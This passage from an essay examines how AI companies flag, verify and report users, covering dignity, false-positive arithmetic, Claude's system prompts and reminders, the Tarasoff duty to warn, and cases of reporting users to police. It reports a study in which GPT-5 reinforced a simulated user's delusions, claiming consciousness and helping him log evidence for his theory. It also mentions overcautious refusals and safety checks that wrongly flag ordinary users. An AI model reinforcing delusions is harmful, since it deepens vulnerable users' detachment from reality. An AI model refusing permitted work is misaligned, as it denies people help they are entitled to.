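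A less intrusive method would be to ask for a person's age once, on the device. A law that California passed in October 2025 requires operating systems, from 2027, to let whoever sets up an account enter the user's age, and to give an age range to apps that request it. A parent who sets up a child's phone could then protect her in every app without any company analysing her conversations. Children who set up their own devices could still lie, so some companies will probably want to keep estimating users' ages as well.

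If a company does estimate ages, it should use as little information as possible, delete any documents after checking them, and make mistakes easy to correct. A mistake could be serious for the novelist, who writes mostly after midnight. OpenAI's system uses the times when people are active, though the company doesn't explain how this affects the result. If the system mistook her for a teenager, and the teenage version followed Altman's original plan, ChatGPT would refuse to discuss her main character's death until she proved she was an adult.

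## Dignity and the wrongly flagged user

An adult who has to show her passport before she can discuss her novel with a chatbot loses some privacy and freedom. She may also feel demeaned, because a company has mistaken her for someone else and left her to prove it wrong. That complaint is about her dignity, and she could still have it if the company deleted the photo of her passport within a minute and restored every feature. Many users could have a similar complaint, because most of the people a classifier flags may not face or pose the danger it is meant to detect.

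### What dignity adds to privacy and autonomy

Guidelines on AI ethics often mention dignity without explaining it, although philosophers have been more specific. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 829 people in four countries about 11 principles that recur in such guidelines. The list it used gives related ideas for most principles, such as consent and choice under "freedom and autonomy", but none for dignity.

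The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or abilities, which people can earn and lose. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge may have a low opinion of a burglar and still let him speak before sentencing. Darwall later argued that a person's dignity includes the standing to make demands on others and hold them to account. On this view, a company can form a mistaken opinion of the novelist without violating her dignity, but it violates her dignity if nothing she says could affect what it does next.

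In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson described a different way to fail someone. We normally argue with other people, thank them, resent them and expect them to answer for what they do. We can also take what he called the objective attitude, and see a person as a case to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought this could be appropriate towards someone with a severe mental illness, and that we sometimes do it with ordinary adults too, perhaps to escape the strain of dealing with them. But we cannot reason with someone while our attitude to her is wholly objective. Suppose a friend who has been arguing with the novelist about her plot suddenly adopts the soothing voice of a nurse. She has lost something because he is no longer reasoning with her, even though he has not restricted her or learned any secret.

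In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about people like her. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence supports him. The jury wrongs him as someone who knows things and can tell them to others. Fricker also distinguishes an informant, who tells us something, from a source of information, from which we draw our own conclusions. A doctor treats a patient as an informant when he asks how she slept, and as a source when he only looks at the rings under her eyes.

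A safety team that reads the novelist's words "this is for my book" purely as a possible sign of concealment treats her as a source of evidence rather than as someone giving her own account. Fricker does not count honest mistakes as injustices, so this may not be one in her sense. The novelist's messages resemble those of someone in danger, and a reviewer could fairly doubt her at first. Fricker also describes people whose account nobody asks for because prejudice has already discredited it. A company that bans someone without asking her anything does something similar, though it may do so to save money.

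False suspicion therefore does not in itself offend against dignity. The novelist's complaint becomes much stronger if she has no chance to answer the suspicion or if her answer makes no difference.

### Whether software can insult anyone

People who act on a mistaken flag can insult the user, even though the flag itself arguably cannot, because an insult expresses a low opinion and a classifier has no opinions. Similarly, if the alarm gate at a shop door sounds because a cashier forgot to remove a tag, the alarm does not seem to insult the customer. But a guard who ignores her receipt and empties her bag in front of the queue does insult her. A manager also insults her if he knows that the gate goes off for hundreds of innocent customers a day and tells the guard to search everyone who sets it off.

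The people who run an AI service are in the manager's position. They decide what the classifier looks for, how many mistakes to accept, what the user sees, and whether anyone reads her reply. Those decisions can show indifference to users even if nobody at the company has heard of the novelist.

Unlike an alarm gate, a chatbot addresses the user in sentences. People readily treat computers as social actors, as Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, so a reply that doubts someone's sanity can hurt as much as the same words from a person. It is unclear whether a language model has anything like an attitude towards the user, but a wrongly flagged user has a complaint either way, because the company trained and instructed the model and is responsible for its reply, much as a bank is responsible for a rude form letter. The complaint is more serious if the company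 told the model to be suspicious than if the reply was a fluke.

### The long conversation reminder

In 2025 some users concluded that Anthropic had told Claude to be suspicious of them. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) contains the instructions Claude received at the start of each conversation from August 5 that year. If Claude noticed signs that someone might unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, it was to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and share its concerns openly, "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing". It could suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trusted. Anthropic also asked Claude to remain "vigilant for escalating detachment from reality", even if the conversation had begun harmlessly.

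The long conversation reminder repeated this passage during long chats, along with instructions to skip flattery and point out flaws in dubious ideas. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude may forget its instructions as a conversation grows, so the company added the reminder to the end of the user's own message. Claude was to follow it if relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Apparently the length of the chat triggered the reminder, without any assessment of the user.

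Some users saw the reminders in the log of Claude's reasoning, which the app displays. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, compares this to sitting in a restaurant and hearing the manager tell the waiter over an intercom to stop being friendly to table 7 and watch for signs of trouble. He thinks users saw themselves treated as problems to be managed, which is close to Strawson's description of the objective attitude. He quotes one user whose long chats all "turned into a meta discussion" about the reminders.

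In his polemical article, he claims serious psychological harm but does not measure it or establish how many people were upset. Still, the complaint about a sudden change in Claude's manner is plausible, because Claude had instructions to be more critical and less flattering, and users encountered those instructions again in the middle of their work.

Fitzgerald wants safety mechanisms to be invisible. That would spare users the shock of reading the reminder, but Claude might still become colder partway through a conversation, and users would no longer have an explanation. He also wants companies to tell users what changes and why, and to let them opt out, which is hard to do if the mechanisms are invisible. His better suggestion is to build caution into the model's training, so that the model behaves the same way throughout the conversation.

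Anthropic had good reason to worry about long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues describe people, some with no psychiatric history, whose delusions began or deepened over hundreds or thousands of exchanges with a chatbot. To study this, a researcher chatted with GPT-5 for 116 turns as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name, said it was conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for his theory.

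The researchers then gave five models either the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, and had each answer the same worrying messages. Human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall, and tended to do worse when given more of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies, and intervened more strongly when given more of it. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models often drew on the existing relationship with Lee and admitted earlier missteps, so that a change of direction would not feel like a betrayal.

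This is a good model for respecting someone whose beliefs may be symptoms. The replies treated Lee as someone to reason with, but did not endorse the simulation theory. The result also weakens the case for the reminder, because Opus 4.5 probably did well without it. The researchers used a developer interface, where the instructions in Anthropic's app do not apply.

Lee was wrong about reality, but people sometimes say true things that sound delusional. Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's former attorney general, told reporters in the 1970s about illegal activity in Nixon's circle, and many people dismissed her as unstable. Psychologists later called the mistake of diagnosing a true belief as a delusion the Martha Mitchell effect. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.1's knowledge was reliable only up to January 2025, so it could not have checked from memory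 a strange but accurate story about later events. If it also treated someone's account as less credible because she had mentioned a bipolar diagnosis, that would come close to testimonial injustice.

In its November 2025 prompt, reproduced in *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), Anthropic dropped the phrase about escalating detachment from reality and asked Claude to watch for any mental health issue that might emerge as a conversation develops. It added that reasonable disagreements with Claude do not count as detachment from reality, and that Claude should avoid condescending assumptions about people's abilities and judgement. The clause about disagreement matters most for dignity, because it means that a user does not confirm the suspicion by arguing back.

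Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) tells Claude to avoid claims about a user's mental state, since it cannot verify what it is told, and never to name a diagnosis that the person has not disclosed. Claude may describe what someone is going through and suggest a doctor. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (November 9, 2026) likewise tells Claude that it cannot diagnose anyone. Claude should assume that the person is a capable adult unless it suspects they are a minor, but it still has to watch for mania and psychosis.

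One instruction in the November prompt is less helpful to the novelist. If Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should avoid asking "safety assessment questions" and instead express concern and offer resources. This could discourage Claude from asking the novelist whether the letter is only for her book, although it could also spare users a checklist of risk questions, which can make someone feel like a case.

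The reminder still exists, but the published prompts mention it without including its text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing its current and earlier prompts but points out that crucial parts remain unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that Anthropic has revised the reminder as it revised the main prompt.

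### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few users face the risk it looks for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.15% (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% (700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

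OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly. If its tools wrongly counted one in a thousand other users, that would add about 1,000 people per million to each figure.

An invented example shows the effect on flags. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk of suicide. A classifier flags 90% of them, and also flags 1% of everyone else by mistake. It therefore produces 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 wrong ones, so only about 12% of its flags are right. The general formula is:

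share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of users who are at risk), d is the share of at-risk users the classifier detects, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags.

Now suppose the same classifier looks for people about to attack somebody, and there are ten of them among the million users.

| Invented example, per million users | Risk of suicide | Danger to others |
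|---|---|---|
| Users to whom the risk applies | 1,500 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 9 |
| Wrong flags | 9,985 | about 10,000 |
| People the classifier misses | 150 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 12% | about 1 in 1,100 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, and only the base rate differs. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 users who are not at risk of suicide, or about one in 111,000 users who are not attackers.

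OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. Its announcement does not give error rates for its detection tools, so the tools could be much more or less accurate than the invented classifier.

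Human review helps, but how much it helps also depends on the base rate. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 5% of the wrong ones. About 71% of the confirmed flags for suicide risk would then be right, compared with only about one in 60 for danger to others.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers are no more likely to be misled by the messages that misled the classifier than by other messages. The novelist's chapters could mislead both for the same reason. Experts also disagree with each other. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were desirable. Judging a person is a different task from judging a reply, but there is no reason to think it is easier.

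### Which mistakes are tolerable

At 12% precision, the suicide classifier makes about seven wrong flags for every right one. This is worthwhile if a flag only triggers a helpline banner, because seven people lose a few seconds and one person in danger sees where to get help. A message to a trusted contact is harder to justify, because it would needlessly frighten seven friends for every one who had reason to worry. A review like the one in the example would reduce this to about two needless alerts for every five justified ones, which may be acceptable if users chose the feature and the message states that it could be mistaken.

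A ban is hard to justify at either level of accuracy. It takes the novelist's drafts from her, and it may cut off a suicidal user from a conversation in which he was willing to talk. When a user is flagged as a danger to others, the flag alone justifies little more than a closer look, because acting on it directly would mean acting against about 1,100 harmless people for every attacker.

Companies can set different thresholds for different responses. If a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 100, the app could show a banner at 30 and send the conversation to a reviewer at 80. The low threshold for the banner would miss fewer people in danger, and the high threshold for review would mean that strangers read fewer innocent people's conversations.

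Weighing totals in this way is necessary but incomplete. If a company could prevent one death by secretly labelling a million people as unstable, the total might look favourable, yet each of the million would have a complaint. Darwall's account suggests also considering the measure from the position of one wrongly flagged person. The novelist can understand that the company cannot tell her apart from a user who means every word, so she could reasonably accept a banner or a question. But she could not reasonably be expected to accept a hidden label that stays on her account after she has explained herself.

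A wrong flag also hurts more when it implies bad character. People can usually forgive being thought sad more easily than being thought dangerous. OpenAI's safety checks in Codex, for example, mistook developers doing ordinary programming for attackers.

### Who gets flagged most

If the invented classifier ran once a week and its mistakes fell at random, about 41% of harmless users would get at least one wrong flag within a year. Real mistakes are probably much less evenly spread, because they tend to fall on people whose work, interests or way of speaking resemble what the classifier is built to detect. Fewer people then get wrong flags, but some, like the novelist, could get them every week.

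Studies have found that other language classifiers flag some groups' writing much more often than others'. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that programs trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. The people who had labelled the training examples had often mistaken dialect for abuse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven programs designed to detect AI-written text wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers but very few by American schoolchildren.

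The first case shows how the injustice Fricker describes can occur even when no prejudiced person makes the final decision. The prejudice enters when people label the examples, and the software then applies it to speakers those people never met.

Unequal error rates can also leave people without help. In 2021 Rebecca Yates Coley and colleagues used records from seven American health systems to test two models that predicted suicide after mental health visits. The models worked well for white, Hispanic and Asian patients but poorly for Black and American Indian patients, so they would have missed many of the patients in those two groups who most needed help. A company that checks only for wrong flags would not find these missed cases.

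Even if a classifier has the same error rates for two groups, a flag can be much better evidence about users in one group than in the other. Suppose 1% of users who have mentioned past depression are at risk, compared with 0.1% of other users, and in both groups the classifier detects 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 48% of flags would be right in the first group, but only about 8% in the second. A company could correct for this by flagging people more readily if they have disclosed a diagnosis, but it would then treat honesty about an illness as a reason for suspicion.

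Wrongly flagged users are easy to forget because nobody keeps statistics on them. They include novelists, nurses who write about dying patients, people who joke about death, and volunteers who answer crisis lines. Companies could test their classifiers on conversations that such people agree to share, and publish the results for each group.

### What a flagged person is owed

If dignity includes the standing to hold others to account, a person whom a company has flagged needs a way to use that standing: reasons she can answer, a human being who can change the decision, and an appeal. In the survey by Carroll and colleagues on medical, financial and educational uses of AI, justice and fairness, a category that includes redress and the ability to challenge decisions, was among the three most valued principles, with privacy and transparency. But the largest group of participants, 47%, had no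 particular preference except for responsibility.

Reasons have to be specific enough for the user to respond to. If she is told "our system read your messages from March 3 as describing your own plans", she can explain that they were for a book, which she couldn't know to do if told only "you broke our rules". In August 2025 Anthropic instructed Claude not to say why it was refusing a request, since explanations came across as "preachy and annoying". Some explanations do, but a short reason is usually less insulting than silence. The prompts for Opus 4.5 omit that instruction and allow Claude to explain, for example, that the app does not permit work on malicious code, and to suggest that the user send feedback to Anthropic.

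Human review catches what the software missed and gives the user somebody to reason with, which matters on Strawson's account. It does neither if the reviewer has ten seconds per case or cannot overrule the classifier. Human review also reduces the user's privacy, so a user who only saw a warning banner might reasonably prefer that nobody read what she wrote. Companies could offer review on request for mild measures and require it before severe ones.

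In a good appeals process, someone other than the first reviewer decides the case by a deadline, and the company deletes any label it cannot support. Anthropic receives few appeals against its bans, but some of the uncontested bans may still have been wrong. Many of the users who did not appeal may have known they had broken the rules, but others may have given up or never found the appeal form. One version of Anthropic's instructions says users have to log in with the banned account to reach it. A company could learn more about whether its decisions were right by reviewing a random sample of them, including ones nobody contested.

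### Having to prove oneself

Identity checks put the burden of proof on the user. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced that from July 8, 2026, the company might ask people to confirm their age or identity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system makes a face template from the person's selfie and compares it with the photo on their ID. Anthropic's spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, said the checks would apply to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal.

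An appeal is better than an immediate ban. But the Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* points out that the policy is broader than this explanation, since Anthropic also mentions routine checks, fraud prevention and security investigations. The company had not specified what leads to a flag, and its spokesperson did not say when the documents would be deleted. A user could therefore have to hand over a passport and a face scan without knowing what she was suspected of doing.

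Anthropic has acknowledged that handing over an ID is "a meaningful ask". It says it does not train its models on the data, and that Persona, the firm that holds the documents, may use them only to verify users and prevent fraud. Users whose check fails can try again several times and then contact the company. But Anthropic does not accept expired documents, temporary paper IDs or digital IDs, so an honest user waiting for a new passport may be unable to clear herself.

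Anthropic's age checks require less personal information than its identity checks. A user can let another firm, Yoti, estimate her age from a selfie without showing any document. Yoti deletes the image immediately after the check, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Anthropic could try to design its identity checks similarly, although it may need to keep some records to stop a banned person from returning.

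A check is also more demeaning when it singles someone out. Customers aren't insulted when a bar asks everyone for ID, but a customer may be if she is the only one at her table who is asked. Checking everybody would intrude on far more people's privacy, however, so it isn't automatically more respectful. If a company checks only some users, it should tell each of them why.

Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up suddenly lost access to Claude Code after Anthropic announced its ID policy. Anthropic does not offer its service in China, so the decision may well have been correct under its rules. Anthropic would still have owed him an explanation, if only so he could tell whether there was a mistake to contest.

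An identity document can settle some doubts, such as whether a user is an adult or is returning under a new name after a ban, but it cannot show whether a letter to a sister is fiction. If Anthropic flagged the novelist because of her chapters and then asked for her passport, proving her identity would not resolve the suspicion. She would benefit more from a text box where she could write two sentences about her book, and from a reviewer with the time to read them and the power to remove the flag.

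## Reporting users to police, family or friends

An informed adult can usually object that a company has no business protecting her from herself, but a user who threatens someone else can't. Soft paternalists leave a man alone once they know that his choice is informed and voluntary, but if he plans to kill his former wife, he is more dangerous for having decided calmly and with full information. The company only has to claim that the danger is real and that telling someone would reduce it, not that it knows what is good for him.

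A user who is reported mainly loses confidentiality, which is a duty to keep private what another person has confided. A doctor who hears a secret from a patient has this duty, unlike a stranger who overhears it on a train, because the patient spoke on the understanding that the doctor would not repeat it. Other patients will speak openly only if doctors keep to that understanding. Professions set different limits on the duty. A Catholic priest may never reveal a confession, while American lawyers may generally reveal what a client told them if doing so would prevent a reasonably certain death, and therapists in many US states must act when a life is in danger.

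### The Tarasoff decisions

The therapists' duty comes from a lawsuit over a 1969 killing in California. Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital told his doctors he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors wanted to confine him and notified the campus police, who let him go when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and after he killed her, her parents sued the university's therapists and police.

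In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that the therapists had a duty to warn. Psychiatrists protested, and the court took the unusual step of rehearing the case. Its second decision, in 1976, created a broader duty to protect. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step, depending on the circumstances.

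American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from one another. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with the patient. It accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality, but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

Two of the judges disagreed with parts of this, and their objections apply to chatbots too. Stanley Mosk thought these therapists could be liable because they had predicted violence, but he would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict it, since he considered such predictions unreliable. William Clark opposed any duty to warn because he expected it to lead to more violence, by driving violent people away from treatment or making them say less during it.

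California's legislature later moved towards Mosk's position. Under a 1985 statute, therapists can be liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Since 2013 they have been able to meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit but do not require therapists to disclose a threat, and four have neither rule.

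Requiring an identifiable victim can exclude very serious threats from the duty to warn. In 1980 the California Supreme Court considered the case of a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and he killed a child within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not said which child he would kill.

### Effects on treatment and violence

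Daniel Givelber and colleagues surveyed therapists in several American cities and reported in 1984 that most had heard of the Tarasoff case. Many wrongly believed that it always called for a warning, although the court had required only reasonable care. A rule that allows for judgement may allow less of it in practice, because people who fear a lawsuit choose the response that is easiest to prove.

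The economist Griffin Edwards tested something close to Clark's prediction in 2014. States adopted laws on the duty to warn at different times, so Edwards could compare homicide rates before and after adoption, and between states. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Violent patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided taking them on.

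The effect is surprisingly large, given how few killers were probably in therapy at the time. States that adopted the duty may also have differed in other ways that affected crime. The estimate is too uncertain to show that the duty backfired. Attacks that a warning prevented are very hard to count, and nobody has good evidence that the duty saved lives on balance either.

### The argument for a duty on AI companies

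Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that a narrow version of the duty could apply to AI companies. The argument for extending it goes roughly like this:

1. The company knows that a user poses a serious danger to someone else.
2. It can act cheaply, for example by calling the police.
3. The other person's life outweighs the user's interest in confidentiality.
4. Anyone who knows about such a danger, and can reduce it cheaply without sacrificing anything more important, has a duty to do so.
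5. So the company has a duty to act.

The first premise depends heavily on the word "knows", because even trained clinicians predict violence poorly. In 1993 Charles Lidz and colleagues followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department in the US and found that 53% of those whom clinicians had considered likely to be violent went on to be violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not caused concern. The clinicians did no better than chance at predicting violence by women. They had met their patients and could ask them questions, whereas a company's reviewer has only the text, usually has no clinical training and may never learn whether he was right.

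A reviewer has one advantage over a therapist, since he may be able to read months of messages from someone who was not trying to make an impression on him. OpenAI's reviewers also have expert help with difficult cases. But in the earlier hypothetical example about how rare true threats are, only about one in 60 of the flags that reviewers confirmed was right, so a company in that position would suspect many people but could rarely be sure that any one of them was a threat.

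Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, suggests limiting the duty to cases that software has flagged and humans have reviewed, beginning with the most serious and credible threats. This is close to Mosk's view that therapists should answer for what they actually concluded. But a company that never monitored its users would then never acquire the duty. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, but to do that they would have to ask what the company should have known, which brings back the problem of predicting violence.

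The second premise is true for the company, since a report takes a few hours of staff time, but most of the other burdens fall on the user. Suppose that one in 60 of the people a company reports really would attack someone, and that police manage to stop a quarter of those attacks. The company would then have to report 240 people to prevent one attack, and 236 of them would be harmless. Many people would accept that if a typical police visit is a short, polite conversation at the door. But if one in every 236 visits to harmless people ended in a death, the reports would on average cause as many deaths as they prevented, assuming that each attack would have killed one person. An attack on a school could kill many more, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when the possible target is a crowd.

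A company with hundreds of millions of users also needs a rule for when to report someone, whereas a therapist with a few dozen patients may face that decision once or twice in a career and can consider the individual patient. A small change in the rule's wording could send police to thousands more homes.

The third premise is hard to dispute when the threat is real. But a company deciding whether to report a user has to weigh a breach of confidence that is certain against a danger that may not exist. Lior thinks this is easier for AI companies than for therapists, because the norms of confidentiality are weaker for software. That describes American law accurately, but it is less convincing as a moral argument, since weak legal protection doesn't show that users have little to lose. Many users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and some wrongly believe that medical privacy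 law covers them.

In September 2025 Sam Altman argued that people's conversations with AI should be as protected as those with a doctor or a lawyer, with exceptions for risks such as a threat to someone's life. If companies want the confidentiality that therapists have, it seems fair that they also accept something like a therapist's duty to warn potential victims. At present users' confidentiality depends on a policy that the company can change, and potential victims have no right to a warning.

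The fourth premise goes further than American law, under which bystanders usually have no duty to help. The Tarasoff court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, whereas a company has no treatment plan for its users and little control over them. But if its chatbot has encouraged a user's anger or helped him develop a plan, the company has helped create the danger and has a stronger reason to act than a therapist who has only listened.

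This supports a fairly narrow duty that applies when company staff have read the messages and concluded that a particular person or place is in serious danger. It helps much less when the staff disagree.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the company's response. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought they pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers declined. The company closed the account without telling anyone outside. A spokeswoman later said the user's activity had not met OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm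 to others".

According to Canadian police, the same user, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself on February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The attack began at a family home and ended at the town's secondary school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 people injured, and The Next Web (2026) reports 27.

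OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. When the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, and wrote that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning from what it could see in June 2025. In April Altman wrote to the town to apologise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment beyond Altman's letter.

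As of April, Lior notes, neither OpenAI nor the authorities had released the messages, so outsiders could not judge whether the managers applied their threshold badly. "Scenarios of gun violence" could describe a plan or a thriller, and if the novelist's next book were about a school shooting, a reviewer might well summarize her chapters the same way. We read the June messages differently now because we know what happened in February. The employees did not know this in June, and people who had read the same text came to opposite conclusions.

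OpenAI's decision to ban the user instead is easier to criticise. The company judged her too dangerous to keep as a customer and then lost sight of her, and nobody else learned that she might be dangerous. A ban enforces the company's rules, but it doesn't protect a potential victim if the user can open another account the next day. OpenAI apparently had no step between closing the account and calling the police. It could, for example, have asked an outside specialist in threat assessment to read the messages with her name removed.

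Another argument for reporting, which applies even when a company isn't sure about a user, is that police can combine reports from different sources. On the gaming platform Roblox, the Tumbler Ridge attacker had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall, and The New York Times found that she had posted on social media about weapons, online violence and her mental health. Each company saw only the activity on its own platform. A report that means little by itself may matter a great deal to an officer who already has another one, though whether it would have in Tumbler Ridge is unknown.

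The same argument would justify reporting almost anything, because any piece of text might matter when combined with what someone else knows, so a company needs criteria for what to report. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be close to carrying out an attack without ever telling ChatGPT the target, method or timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

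The change makes sense, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. But a reviewer can look for a target, a means and a time, and a colleague can check them. Requiring them also protects people who are only ranting, since most angry people never set a time. Without that requirement, more depends on each reviewer's judgement, and two users who write much the same thing are more likely to be treated differently.

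O'Leary's letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before February 26, which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the criteria were also in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention such a review. This precaution would have taken fairly little work, as the company had already identified the users who worried it most.

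### Two users whom companies reported

In May 2026 OpenAI sent the FBI an emergency disclosure about a 25-year-old former bank analyst in Florida who had written to ChatGPT over about two months about killing his former girlfriend. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports from court records that the FBI passed the disclosure to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. According to the sworn statement supporting his arrest, quoted in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026), he wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month, or when she got back from a cruise. He described a plan for a murder-suicide, said he was tracking her schedule, and listed a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun that he claimed to have bought.

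These messages contained a target, a means and a time, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's older criteria. The woman had also kept harassing messages from an anonymous sender, and detectives matched details in them to the man's chats. The disclosure thus helped the police to show who had been frightening her.

On August 13 he pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means the court enters no formal conviction, and sentenced him to eight years' probation. He must wear an ankle monitor for two of those years, complete a programme for abusive partners and have no contact with the woman. Berrien writes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that the judge accepted the deal only because the woman had agreed to it.

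The plea establishes that he threatened and stalked her, but not whether he would have killed her. His lawyer said that he owned no guns and had been going through a difficult mental health episode. A deputy who read the chats saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning. But the deputy had only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, as Berrien notes, citing The Palm Beach Post. The missing replies matter for fairness because a threat that a user volunteers differs from one that a chatbot drew out of him with a string of questions. A company that reports someone should include enough of the chatbot's replies for police to tell which kind of threat it was.

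The second case is less clear. An arrest report cited by Constantin alleges that a woman in Florida wrote to Claude on September 26, 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the statements, and a human review team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said that she used AI like a "diary".

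Prosecutors charged her on September 30 with making a written threat of a mass shooting. This is a second-degree felony in Florida, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The court set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for November 2. The charge does not prove that she wrote the messages or that she meant them.

If the messages read as the arrest report alleges, Anthropic had good reason to tell someone, because they named a target and mentioned a weapon, and a company can't easily find out by itself whether a sheriff's office is in danger. The arrest that followed is more troubling. Florida's statute covers threats sent in any manner in which another person may view them. That presumably excludes a threat in a diary nobody else sees, but it may include one typed to a chatbot, because the company's staff can read the conversation.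 Safety review could therefore make a private outburst a crime, and the user may not know that the review exists.

A company can decide whether to send a report, but not whether an officer will respond with a conversation, a search or a felony charge. It can tell users plainly, before they start confiding, that staff may read threats and pass them to the police. The Lee County sheriff told the public that users "are never truly anonymous" after he had arrested the woman, which was too late to help her.

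Reports like this may be becoming more common. In *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Downing (2026) counted the woman's conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August. The companies' rules leave them considerable freedom. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests for data is stricter about emergencies and requires a danger of death or serious physical injury. A threat to property alone seems too little to justify breaking a confidence, unless people are likely to be inside.

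Neither company's published process includes warning the intended victim directly, although the Tarasoff case centered on the failure to do so. Direct warnings are difficult in practice because a user may mention only a first name, and a frightening message from an AI company could easily look like a fraud. Police are better able to find the person and explain the danger. But if they decide not to act on a report, as the campus police did in 1969, the intended victim may not be warned.

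### Suicide risk and the police

OpenAI is willing to call the police about users who threaten others, but not about those who threaten only themselves, whom ChatGPT steers towards help. Gizmodo reports that the company set out this distinction in 2025. In August of that year, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Privacy can't be the whole explanation, because the former bank analyst's messages were just as private.

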